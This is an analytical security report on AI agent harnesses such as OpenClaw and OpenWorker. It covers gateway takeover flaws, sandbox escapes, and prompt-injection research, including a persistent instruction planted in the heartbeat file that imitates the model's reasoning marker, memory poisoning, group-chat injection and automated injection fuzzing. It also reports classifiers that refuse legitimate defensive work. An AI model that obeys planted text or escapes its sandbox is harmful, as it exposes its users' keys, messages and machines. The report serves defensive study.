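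The models have also become good enough at hacking for misuse to do serious damage. In the Hugging Face break-in, they found and used previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, found two unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could have combined. It also found over 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel, or core, that could let a program gain extra privileges. An attacker who searched OpenWorker in a similar way could harm its users, because the harness holds the tokens for their mail and calendars.

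Critics of the safeguards reply that attackers can use other models. The technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions, especially open models.

The strength of this argument depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon report, and GLM 5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation, but neither case tested the hardest work. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model.

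If Kimi or GLM can find a flaw in OpenWorker, a refusal by Fable 5 protects nobody, because an attacker can use one of those models instead. If only the strongest closed models can find it, a refusal hides the flaw from attackers for a while, but also from Ng's team. That delay helps only if the team can find the flaw another way before open-weight models catch up.

Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning. It says that when many widely available models can find a vulnerability, letting Fable find and fix it is beneficial. The two sides disagree less about principle than Ng's letter suggests. They still disagree about how many harmless requests the classifiers should be allowed to block, and how easily a real defender can avoid being blocked.

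### Access for verified defenders

In July, Ng's team could have applied to Anthropic's free Cyber Verification Program for reduced safeguards on Opus, but not on Fable 5. The program, described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, covered only the Opus and Sonnet model families. Applicants normally received a decision within two business days.

Anthropic also relaxed the rule itself that month. Its new model, Opus 5, kept Fable 5's safeguards except that all users could now search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic still blocked the same search in compiled programs, which people cannot easily read. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to trigger about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's. The change gives open-source projects most of what Ng wanted, without requiring anyone to prove ownership. Attackers can read the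 source too, so Anthropic evidently judged that defenders would gain more than attackers.

Anthropic handles its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, differently. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer a model directly. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan code they own, but they receive only a list of flaws with suggested fixes and cannot ask the model for an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

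By October, individual open-source maintainers could apply for the lowest of three access levels, which includes Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an identity document and sets a two-day target for these decisions. This level covers checking whether a suspected flaw is real, but authorised break-in tests need a higher level open only to organisations. Nearly all participants must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, which may put off people who share Ng's unease about retention terms.

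OpenAI admits that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". It already offered verified defenders fewer restrictions through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it opened to Hugging Face after the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August, when OpenAI introduced two further levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol for work such as code review and incident response. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

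Removing the outer safeguards does not remove the refusals that a model learned in training. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
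| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Ng's team wanted a code review, a milder request than these, so the table doesn't show whether Blue would have been enough. It does suggest that a team could complete the review with Blue and then be refused when it asked for a working attack to confirm a serious finding.

Both companies mainly verify the person or organisation rather than the ownership of each piece of code. An approved researcher could still scan a stranger's project, but the company knows who the researcher is, monitors the work and can withdraw access. This seems a sensible substitute for verifying ownership, which no model can do. It suits a small core team better than an open-source project's wider community, since a volunteer who wants to help for one evening has to apply first.

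### OpenWorker as its own reviewer

On August 25, Ng announced a version of OpenWorker with three built-in security agents. The first scans a user's code for vulnerabilities. The second checks dependencies, the outside packages that a program relies on, for malicious code. The third looks for cloud account settings that would let an attacker in. Ng wants developers to do more of this work before they deploy software. He says open-weight models help with legitimate tasks that closed ones may refuse, such as reproducing a known exploit to defend against it.

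Besides local models, Ng lists "stealth preview models like Ox Alpha" as an option. Companies offer stealth models for testing without identifying themselves. A team that used one to scan unreleased code would send the code, and any flaws in it, to a company it could not identify.

The announcement gives no figures for how many flaws the agents find or miss. Even so, a specific finding is useful whichever agent produced it, because a person can check it. For example, an agent, even OpenWorker itself, could list any of OpenWorker's 159 connector tools that change something outside the machine but lack the `requires_approval` flag. A developer could confirm each case by reading the tool's definition and running it with a test account.

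This checking takes time. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project to help open-source maintainers, security engineers reviewed every finding by hand because the models also produce many false positives (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026). Ng's letter doesn't describe how the team confirmed its agents' findings.

A review that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The model may have missed a flaw, as any reviewer can, or the harness may not have passed it all the code. A bug in the harness's file-reading tool, for example, could silently cut off the end of a long file. If OpenWorker contained a backdoor, the harness could also withhold the file containing it. Ng rightly says that security teams can audit the open harness for backdoors, but they should read the code themselves or use a different harness.

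The code under review can also mislead the model reviewing it. Strangers write most of a program's dependencies, and a malicious package could include a comment that marks a certain file as already inspected and passed. If the model believes the comment and skips the file, OpenWorker's approval gate can't catch the omission, because the gate only checks tool calls.

Reproducing an exploit is also risky because the agent has to run attack code. OpenAI advises its Daybreak users to do security work in an isolated environment without access to sensitive systems or the open internet. The same advice applies to OpenWorker, because it otherwise runs on a laptop that may hold the user's mail tokens.

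Codex used a different model and harness from OpenWorker, and it had mapped the possible attack routes before it stopped. Ng's team could have used that map as an outside check that the OpenWorker review had examined every route. The letter doesn't say whether they did, or whether the review covered how OpenWorker starts MCP servers, the subject of users' most serious complaint. Once the flaws are fixed, the team could publish the findings, the prompts and the exact version of the code so that outsiders could repeat the review with other tools.

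## How outsiders could take over OpenClaw through its gateway

Outside researchers have also reviewed OpenClaw, and their reports give the cause of each flaw, its severity and the version that fixed it, which Ng's letter leaves out. In the first four months of 2026, three security companies told the project about ways to take control of its gateway, the local server that connects the agent to everything else. Two of these attacks began when the user opened a malicious web page and did not involve fooling the language model.

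### What the gateway connects

Each computer that runs OpenClaw has one gateway, which stays on in the background. The gateway holds the connections to all the user's chat channels, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. The user controls it through a browser dashboard, a Mac app or the command line. It also links to paired devices, which the project calls nodes. A paired phone, for example, can give the agent access to its camera and location.

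The agent's tools can run shell commands and operate a web browser. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and found that OpenClaw typically runs with the user's privileges and that its main session has no sandbox by default. The agent's commands can therefore reach any file the user can open.

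A program connecting to the gateway normally has to present a token (a long random string) or a password, and a new device needs the user's approval before it can pair. The gateway can skip the approval for connections from the same computer, so that users don't have to confirm their own programs.

Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a caller who passes these checks is trusted across the whole gateway. An attacker who gets this far doesn't need the user's WhatsApp login or Slack password, because the gateway is already signed in. They can tell the agent to search the user's messages or write to a client in the user's name. If they can also run commands, they can copy the stored credentials. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* reports that OpenClaw kept API keys and other credentials unencrypted in one folder, and that deleted ones could remain in backup files. An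 attacker could keep using stolen keys after the user repaired the gateway.

On an ordinary installation, the gateway listens only on 127.0.0.1, so other machines cannot connect to it. But the user's web browser is on the same computer and runs code from every site the user visits.

### A link that gave away the token

CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in how OpenClaw's dashboard handled links that included a gateway address. According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the dashboard saved the address without checking it, connected to it at once, and sent the user's stored token as part of the connection. Each step looks harmless by itself, but together they let an attacker's link send the token to the attacker's server. The company's automated code analysis flagged the sequence, and one of its researchers then worked out what an attacker could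 do with it.

A stolen token is of limited use against a gateway on a laptop, because the attacker cannot reach the laptop directly. The researcher found a second fault that got around this. Browsers generally stop one website from interacting freely with another, but they do not apply the same limits to WebSockets, the two-way connections that OpenClaw uses. Instead, the server is supposed to check each connection's origin, meaning the website it comes from. OpenClaw's gateway did not, so a page in the user's own browser could connect to it and present the stolen token.

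The attack required a user who had logged in to the dashboard to open a malicious page. It gave the attacker remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run any command on someone else's machine. OpenClaw's approval prompts and its optional container, a form of sandbox, could not stop the attack because the stolen token also let the attacker change settings, including turning off the prompts and moving commands out of the container.

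Some users may not have had prompts for an attacker to switch off. According to depthfirst, OpenClaw prompted users by default before running dangerous commands, but the project's current documentation lists running commands without prompts as a deliberate default for a single trusted user.

The project's advisory, listed in OSV as *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a common severity scale based on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw by adding a dashboard prompt for the user to confirm a new gateway address. depthfirst's February 1 report advised users to replace any token that might have leaked. It lists versions up to 2026.1.24-1 as vulnerable, but the advisory extends the range to 2026.1.28, which is the safer figure to follow. Someone else had independently reported the same bug, so an attacker could plausibly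 have found it too.

### ClawJacked: guessing the local password

The January fix stopped the dashboard from giving away the token, but some web pages could still connect to the gateway. As of February, the gateway did not check the origin of some connections that were not identified as coming from the dashboard. Researchers at Oasis Security found that a web page could use such a connection to guess the user's password.

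Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains why guessing worked. The gateway limited failed logins, but it neither applied the limit to connections from the same computer nor logged their failures. Oasis made hundreds of guesses a second from a browser. After a correct guess, the page's code could register as a new device, which the gateway approved automatically. These exemptions suited OpenClaw's own local programs, but the developers had apparently not considered that a website could also connect through the user's browser.

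According to OSV's advisory, *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), an attacker's web page could exploit the flaw only under certain conditions. The gateway had to be reachable from the same computer, which is the default. The user had to have chosen a password rather than a token, the password had to be guessable, and the user had to open the attacker's page. Oasis's summary is broader, saying that the flaw lets any website take full control of the agent.

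How long the guessing takes depends heavily on the password. At 500 guesses a second, a page could try a few hundred common passwords in about a second, and a dictionary of 100,000 words in a little over three minutes. Trying every string of eight random lower-case letters would take about 13 years, and the user would have to keep the page open throughout. Most passwords that people invent are much more like dictionary words than random strings.

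A correct guess gave the attacker an operator session. In its test, Oasis connected from an unrelated website and exchanged messages with the agent, and the user saw no sign of it. An attacker could also read the gateway's settings and logs and list the paired devices. Oasis argues that the attacker could then have the agent search Slack for API keys or run commands on a paired machine.

The published severity scores differ. The advisory gives 7.5 on version 3 of CVSS and 5.7 on version 4, and GitHub's database labels the flaw moderate. *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, shows 7.5 on version 4, a score supplied by the security company VulnCheck. The 5.7 is based on the assumptions that the attacker already has some access to the machine and cannot read confidential data there. Neither assumption fits an attack that starts from a website and gives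 the attacker access to logs and settings, so 7.5 is more believable.

The project released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report. The gateway now checks the origin of browser connections more widely, limits password guesses from browsers even on the same computer, and no longer pairs such connections silently. Until late May, the login limits still had a gap for connections from outside a browser, according to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.25 < 2026.5.26 WebSocket Rate Limit Bypass*. The only effect it lists is that an attacker could slow the gateway down.

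Some press reports gave the wrong CVE number for ClawJacked. Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Agents* identifies it as CVE-2026-25253, the January flaw. A user who looked up that number would find that version 2026.1.29 fixed it, and might not install the ClawJacked fix released four weeks later.

### Four flaws for an attacker already inside

Vladimir Tokarev of the security company Cyera found four more flaws, which the company reported to the project in April. According to Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026), they help code that is already running inside the agent's sandbox to escape and take over, but they don't let a stranger in from a web page. An attacker could get that code running through a malicious plugin, for example, or by planting an instruction that the model follows.

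| Flaw | Fault | What it allowed | Cyera's score | Score in the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44113 | A file could change between the check and the read | Reading files outside the sandbox | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-44112 | A file could change between the check and the write | Changing files outside the sandbox | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| CVE-2026-44115 | The allowlist missed text that the shell would expand | Revealing keys through an approved command | 8.8 | Moderate, no number |
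| CVE-2026-44118 | Programs could declare themselves the owner | Control of settings and scheduled tasks | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The two file flaws affect OpenShell, one of the sandbox systems that OpenClaw can use. When the agent saves a file, OpenShell checks that the location is inside the permitted folder and then writes. Between the check and the write, hostile code could replace part of the path with a symbolic link, a shortcut to another place on the disk, and OpenShell would write the file there. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. OpenWorker has the same kind of fault, still unfixed, in its web fetching, where it looks up a site's address once to check it and again to connect. OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) describes the fix for reads, in which OpenClaw now opens the file first and then checks the file it opened.

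The allowlist flaw comes from how the shell handles blocks of text included in a command as input. In some of these blocks, the shell replaces variable names with their values. According to GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026), an approved command could therefore look safer than what the shell would run. Since programs often keep API keys in such variables, the command could return a key that nobody had agreed to reveal. OpenClaw now rejects this kind of expansion in commands it checks against the allowlist.

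The ownership flaw let a local program use tools that OpenClaw reserves for the owner. The program could state in its request that it was the owner, and OpenClaw accepted the statement, so the attack needed no timing or clever text. The fix, described in the advisory that Corgea's *OpenClaw* reproduces, is to give the owner and other callers different tokens and to identify the owner from the token alone. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026), published in July, covers a related flaw found soon afterwards, which gave callers other than the owner another way to avoid the owner-only rules on the same local connection.

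Headlines featured Cyera's severity score of 9.6 for the write flaw, but the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), gives it only 5.3. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38245* (2026), the higher score assumes that the attack is easy, that damage beyond the sandbox counts as damage to a separate system, and that the attacker can disable the machine. The advisory assumes the opposite in all three cases. It seems right that winning a race against the sandbox is difficult, but a flaw whose whole effect is to escape the sandbox does reach another system. Changing only that assumption raises the advisory's score to 6.3.

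Version 2026.4.22 fixed all four flaws. The project published its advisories for the two file flaws and the allowlist flaw on May 4. Cyera's report followed on May 15, so users had time to update before the full account appeared. The file flaws mattered only to people who had set up an OpenShell sandbox, because without one the agent's commands could already read and write those files.

### Familiar faults with a longer reach

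Missing origin checks and unlimited password guesses are long-standing problems in web development and have nothing to do with language models. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research argue that many flaws in agents belong to such well-known types. Their evidence includes penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) that they carried out on two proprietary agent systems in 2025. One was a bug-fixing assistant that could run only commands from an approved list. The testers took over the server by using little-known features of some approved commands to start other commands. This flaw is similar to Cyera's allowlist flaw, and it went undetected despite the stricter review that proprietary products are supposed to get.

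A missing origin check has larger consequences in an agent because it gives outsiders access to more. In a program that shows photos on the user's computer, it might expose the photos, whereas in OpenClaw it exposed the user's messages, files, paired devices and shell.

The IBM team studied OpenClaw's design but did not attack the system. They credited it with several layers of defence, including pairing, allowlists and optional containers. They also found that rules can apply at four levels (the whole installation, the agent, the session and the tool), with a complicated order of precedence. A user can easily write a rule that doesn't do what they intended, and an automatic audit won't flag it because the rule is valid.

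Their more serious concern is that OpenClaw acts with the user's privileges, so it can edit its own settings and code. An attacker who got a planted instruction past the model could, in theory, make the agent turn off its own protections. If the user's account can run administrator commands without a password, which some people set up for convenience, the agent could also change passwords on the machine and lock the user out. Even an update that fixed every bug would not remove this risk, because the agent needs some of the same abilities to do its job.

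### How many gateways were on the internet

By default, an ordinary OpenClaw installation accepts connections only from the user's own machine, so scans of the internet don't find its gateway. Some people made their gateways reachable from outside for convenience, and others may have done so without noticing. OpenClaw's container images, ready-made packages that people often run on servers, accept outside connections by default, and the project tells their users to require a login. According to Tenable, researchers found many dashboards on the public internet without a password. Tenable also describes a flaw that let outsiders bypass the login when the gateway was behind a reverse proxy, a program that passes visitors' requests on to it. The flaw again came from how the gateway handled local connections.

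Estimates of how many gateways were exposed vary widely:

- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 on January 31 by searching for the titles of dashboard pages. It searched for the project's two earlier names, so it would have missed any dashboard that already carried the new one.
- Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 for the security company Bitsight between January 27 and February 8. A count over two weeks can include servers that were never online at the same time.
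- SecurityScorecard, another security company, found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports. Counting addresses instead of installations would have lowered its figure by more than a quarter. Its total later passed 135,000, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.
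- On March 31, Censys confirmed 63,070 live installations by contacting them. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) describes this as a sharp fall from a peak in February.

At the RSAC 2026 security conference, Etay Maor of Cato Networks ran a live search, also using Censys data, that returned almost 500,000 results, up from 230,000 a week earlier, according to Claw Times. The larger figure is nearly eight times the confirmed March count. The search terms probably explain most of the gap, since a search can match servers that only resemble OpenClaw or have since gone offline. The confirmed count is better evidence of how many were running.

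In May, Cyera cited about 65,000 exposed servers from the scanner Shodan and about 180,000 from another, ZoomEye. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38248* (2026) gives 245,000, the sum of the two. But both services scan the same internet, and the sum counts any server they both found twice. If both counts are accurate, the total is at least 180,000 and almost certainly less than 245,000, since the two scanners probably found many of the same servers. Outdated entries could bring the real number below 180,000. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* more sensibly gives the two counts as a range.

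### Exposed, vulnerable and attacked

Strangers can contact an exposed gateway, but they can't necessarily get in. It may run a patched version, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* notes that most of the installations Censys found in January still required a token. Figures from SecurityScorecard's research for the share that were vulnerable vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine reports 63 percent, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 percent. The company also linked 1,493 installations to known vulnerabilities, which is under 4 percent of the 40,214. These figures cannot all measure the same thing, and multiplying any of them by another source's count of exposed servers could give a wrong total.

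A gateway can be vulnerable even if it isn't exposed to the internet. Both browser attacks worked against laptops that scanners couldn't detect, so the scans leave out many of the people those flaws put at risk.

There is much less evidence of actual attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rates how far attackers have got with a flaw. On February 3, it recorded a demonstration of the January flaw but no attacks on real users, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). It rated ClawJacked "none", according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32025*. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44115* (2026) shows that CISA gave Cyera's allowlist flaw the same rating on May 7, eight days before Cyera published its report. Ratings made this early cannot rule out later attacks.

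SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches. This is weak evidence that anyone broke in through OpenClaw, because people often run it on rented servers, whose addresses pass from one customer to the next. An attacker could also have entered through other software on the same machine. SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs decoy servers to watch what attackers try, recorded 52 requests between March 10 and April 13 that looked for OpenClaw or other AI tools. Requests to decoys don't show whether the same search succeeded elsewhere.

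## Instructions hidden in messages and web pages that OpenClaw reads

An attacker who cannot reach the gateway may still be able to control OpenClaw by getting it to read hidden instructions. The agent opens emails, group chats, web pages, shared documents and code repositories as part of its work, and strangers can write in many of them.

As in the example of the client's email thread, the model may mistake a sentence in the stranger's text for an instruction and return a tool call. In some attacks, that call also writes the instruction into a file that OpenClaw will load again, so the instruction can take effect days later.

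The harness helps the model tell its sources apart by labeling each item in the input with a role, such as "user" or "tool result". Developers train models not to follow instructions in tool results. This protection depends on how well the training worked and on whether the harness applies the right label.

### A web page that led to new orders every 30 minutes

In February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that instructions in a web page could make OpenClaw run an attacker's code. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking the agent to summarise a page that contained instructions to run a shell command. The researchers made these instructions look like the model's own reasoning by copying a marker that OpenClaw's standing instructions tell the model to use. The model issued the command,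 and OpenClaw ran it outside any sandbox without asking the user. The command downloaded a script from the researchers' server and ran it.

The researchers then had their script add a few lines to HEARTBEAT.md, a file of standing tasks, though they could have done immediate damage instead. When a new session begins, OpenClaw copies this file into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. By default, it also prompts the model every 30 minutes to carry out whatever the file lists. The new lines were instructions to visit the researchers' server, look for tasks and do them.

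The user had asked for one summary, but the researchers could now send the agent new commands every half hour. They used this access to collect the API keys and messaging tokens that OpenClaw stored unencrypted. Starting a new conversation would not have helped, because the instruction was already in the file. The user would have had to find and delete the added lines, then replace every stolen key.

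The post omits the model's name and how often the attack worked, so it shows that the attack can work but not how likely it is to succeed. If shell commands had required the user's approval, the user could have stopped the attack at the first command.

McCauley and colleagues also recommend a rule from older computer security, that a program should not be able to rewrite the instructions it is running. OpenClaw breaks this rule because the model can edit the files that make up its system prompt. If the harness required the user's approval for every change to those files, an injected command could not add a standing task unnoticed. The user would also have to approve useful changes, such as a new reminder.

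### Instructions that wait in memory

OpenClaw keeps its memories of the user in another plain text file. In a smaller test, HiddenLayer's researchers got the model to change this file so that the agent wrote only in capital letters in every later session.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) describes a more worrying possibility, in which an instruction hidden in a forwarded "Good morning" message stays in memory for a week before taking effect. An attacker could also spread an instruction over several messages that each look harmless. The company, which sells security products, reports no test of either attack, but it does identify a real weakness in the design. OpenClaw stores the user's wishes and text from web pages in the same way, without recording which is which.

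*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested 30 cases for each of several files that OpenClaw keeps between sessions, and counted how often the agent later carried out the attacker's action. For the memory file, the rate was 43.3 percent with GPT-5.4, 70.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 80.0 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93.3 percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For another file, SOUL.md, GPT-5.4's rate was only 20.0 percent, but it also completed just 16.7 percent of the users' own tasks, so the low rate may partly reflect a general failure to complete tasks.

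The same benchmark includes 30 ordinary injections, which act within a single session. They succeeded in 23.3 percent of cases against Codex and 16.7 percent against Claude Code. Neither agent is OpenClaw, so the gap does not prove that stored instructions are more dangerous. That is still plausible, because OpenClaw builds its system prompt partly from saved files and the model cannot identify who wrote each line.

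*ZoneClaw* (2026) proposes dividing the memory of such agents into zones to limit what planted text can influence. This division can also disrupt legitimate work. In one case study, a legitimate task failed when the part of the agent that plans handed over to the part that acts.

### Outside text that OpenClaw trusted too much

OpenClaw itself has sometimes put strangers' text where only trusted instructions should go. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) describes such a flaw in the Slack connection. OpenClaw could copy a Slack channel's topic and description into the system prompt, so anyone allowed to edit them could write text that the model would treat as more trustworthy than an ordinary message. Version 2026.2.3 fixed the flaw.

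The advisory's title mentions remote code execution, but its CVSS settings give a score of only 3.7 out of 10. They describe an attack that is difficult, needs some action by the user and does limited damage. The low score is a reasonable measure of the risk the flaw added, because an agent connected to Slack reads strangers' messages anyway. But if the model did follow the planted text, the damage would depend on the agent's tools, which could include the shell.

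Folder names caused a similar problem. OpenClaw tells the model which folder it is working in, and before version 2026.2.15 it copied the path into the system prompt unchanged. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27001* (2026), a name containing line breaks or invisible formatting characters could break up the prompt and insert the attacker's instructions. The fix removes those characters, so a folder name can no longer start a new line and look like a separate part of the prompt, but it can still contain an instruction in plain words.

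This advisory's score is 8.6, on a newer version of the scale. The score is based on the assumption that the attacker needs no help from the user, although somebody has to run OpenClaw inside the oddly named folder. An attacker could arrange that by sharing a project for the user to work on, but editing a Slack topic seems at least as easy. The difference between 3.7 and 8.6 is therefore due more to the assumptions behind the scores than to any difference in danger.

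Strangers had even more influence over OpenClaw in group chats. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw version 2026.3.24 on a rented server with working test accounts for email, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram. They posted 15 malicious requests in group chats, and OpenClaw carried out all 15 with each of five models. The sender did not need to be paired with OpenClaw or be able to message it privately.

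The harness caused this by giving every group member's message the role "user", the same label it gave the owner's. Even a model that ignored all instructions in tool results would have had little basis for refusing a group member's instructions. OpenClaw restricts some tools to the owner, but Zhao and colleagues found that strangers could still influence the model. The project's security guidance assumes that people who share an agent trust each other, but the default setting let anyone in a group address the agent, and many work channels include people the owner barely knows.

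### How VeriGrey searches for an injection that works

A model that ignores one clumsy injection may still follow a better one. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, automated the search for better ones, using a method called fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program many varied inputs to find those that make it misbehave. They designed VeriGrey for developers who want to test their own agents. It works like this:

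1. VeriGrey gives the agent an ordinary task, plants a standard injected message in something the agent will read, and records the tool calls that follow.
2. A language model rewrites the message, using the user's task, the failed attempt and the record of tool calls.
3. VeriGrey runs the agent again. If the attacker's goal succeeds, VeriGrey saves the message as a vulnerability.
4. If the attack fails but the agent used a new tool, or used its tools in a new order, VeriGrey keeps the message and rewrites it further.

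The rewriting presents the attacker's goal as a necessary part of the user's task. In one example, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI has to fix a bug, and the planted text claims that the fix requires reading a secret file. The tool calls show whether a message is getting closer to working, even before the attack succeeds.

The researchers tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, team chat, travel and banking. They allowed 100 runs of the agent for each task. They also wrote a baseline, which rewrites messages without linking them to the user's task and ignores the tool calls. The table shows the share of attacker goals achieved at least once.

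| Model | All tasks, baseline | All tasks, VeriGrey | Email and calendar, baseline | Email and calendar, VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 16.1% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 9.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 40.2% | 63.7% |

These figures are not the chance that a single email will work, because VeriGrey had many tries at each goal. All three models are also old now. The comparison between the two methods is more informative. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey's success rate fell from 70.7 to 44.0 percent when the researchers stopped it from linking the message to the user's task, and to 59.6 percent when they removed the feedback from tool calls. A planted line in the client's email thread would therefore be more dangerous if it claimed to be about the meeting.

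For OpenClaw, the researchers used malicious skills rather than emails or web pages. They took ten skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, that security scanners had flagged. Only one of the ten original skills triggered harmful behaviour with each of the three models tested. VeriGrey then rewrote each skill, using up to 20 runs to find a version that worked. It succeeded with all ten skills on Kimi K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. In one case, the agent recognised that the text was probably an attack but still ran the attacker's command.

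A test that uses only known attacks can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is. The result also shows that a model can spot an attack and still not stop.

### How often newer models follow injected text

*LivePI* tested OpenClaw in conditions close to ordinary use, because the email and chat accounts were real. In the email test, the user asked OpenClaw to check the five most recent emails and reply. One email contained an instruction to do something harmful, such as send a summary of the inbox to a stranger or switch off the firewall. The researchers also hid instructions in a to-do list on the machine and in an online tutorial.

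| Model | Instruction in an email (50 cases) | In a local document (50 cases) | In an online tutorial (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 34% | 0% |

Each email case is worth two percentage points, so Opus 4.6's 2 percent is a single success. The differences between 2 and 6 percent could easily be due to chance. The source of the text can matter a lot. GLM-5 followed half of the instructions in the local document but none in the tutorial.

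*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found much higher attack success rates in tasks with legal documents and correspondence. In OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 65.0 percent of cases against GPT-5.2, 59.1 percent against GPT-5.4 and 12.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. The two GPT models did about as badly in OpenAI's own agent software, so OpenClaw was not the main cause of their failures. One of the most effective attacks replaced an email's recipient and succeeded in up to 88.2 percent of cases with GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw. A model looking for suspicious commands may not notice such a small change to a task the user requested.

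Later models resist hidden instructions better. The security company Gray Swan collects attacks from public competitions and estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the figure is 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 called that model its most robust yet on the external benchmark.

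OpenClaw users may see different rates, because GPT-6 Astra had its safeguards switched on in the Gray Swan test and the Opus 5 browser result comes from Anthropic's own software. VentureBeat reports that single attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03 percent of the time without safeguards and 2.09 percent with them.

Comparisons between companies are also uncertain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers injection tests that Gray Swan ran partly inside OpenClaw, and it warns that the automated attacker had trained against Claude models. That attacker may be worse at finding other models' weaknesses. No company has reached zero successful attacks on every test. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks even on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

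### Why a low rate still matters

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the attacks in OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, so *p* was 0.21 percent. At that rate, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success. The attacker could instead send one message to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail and expect about 21 agents to comply. Most real attacks are probably weaker than OpenAI's test attacks, but sending an email costs almost nothing.

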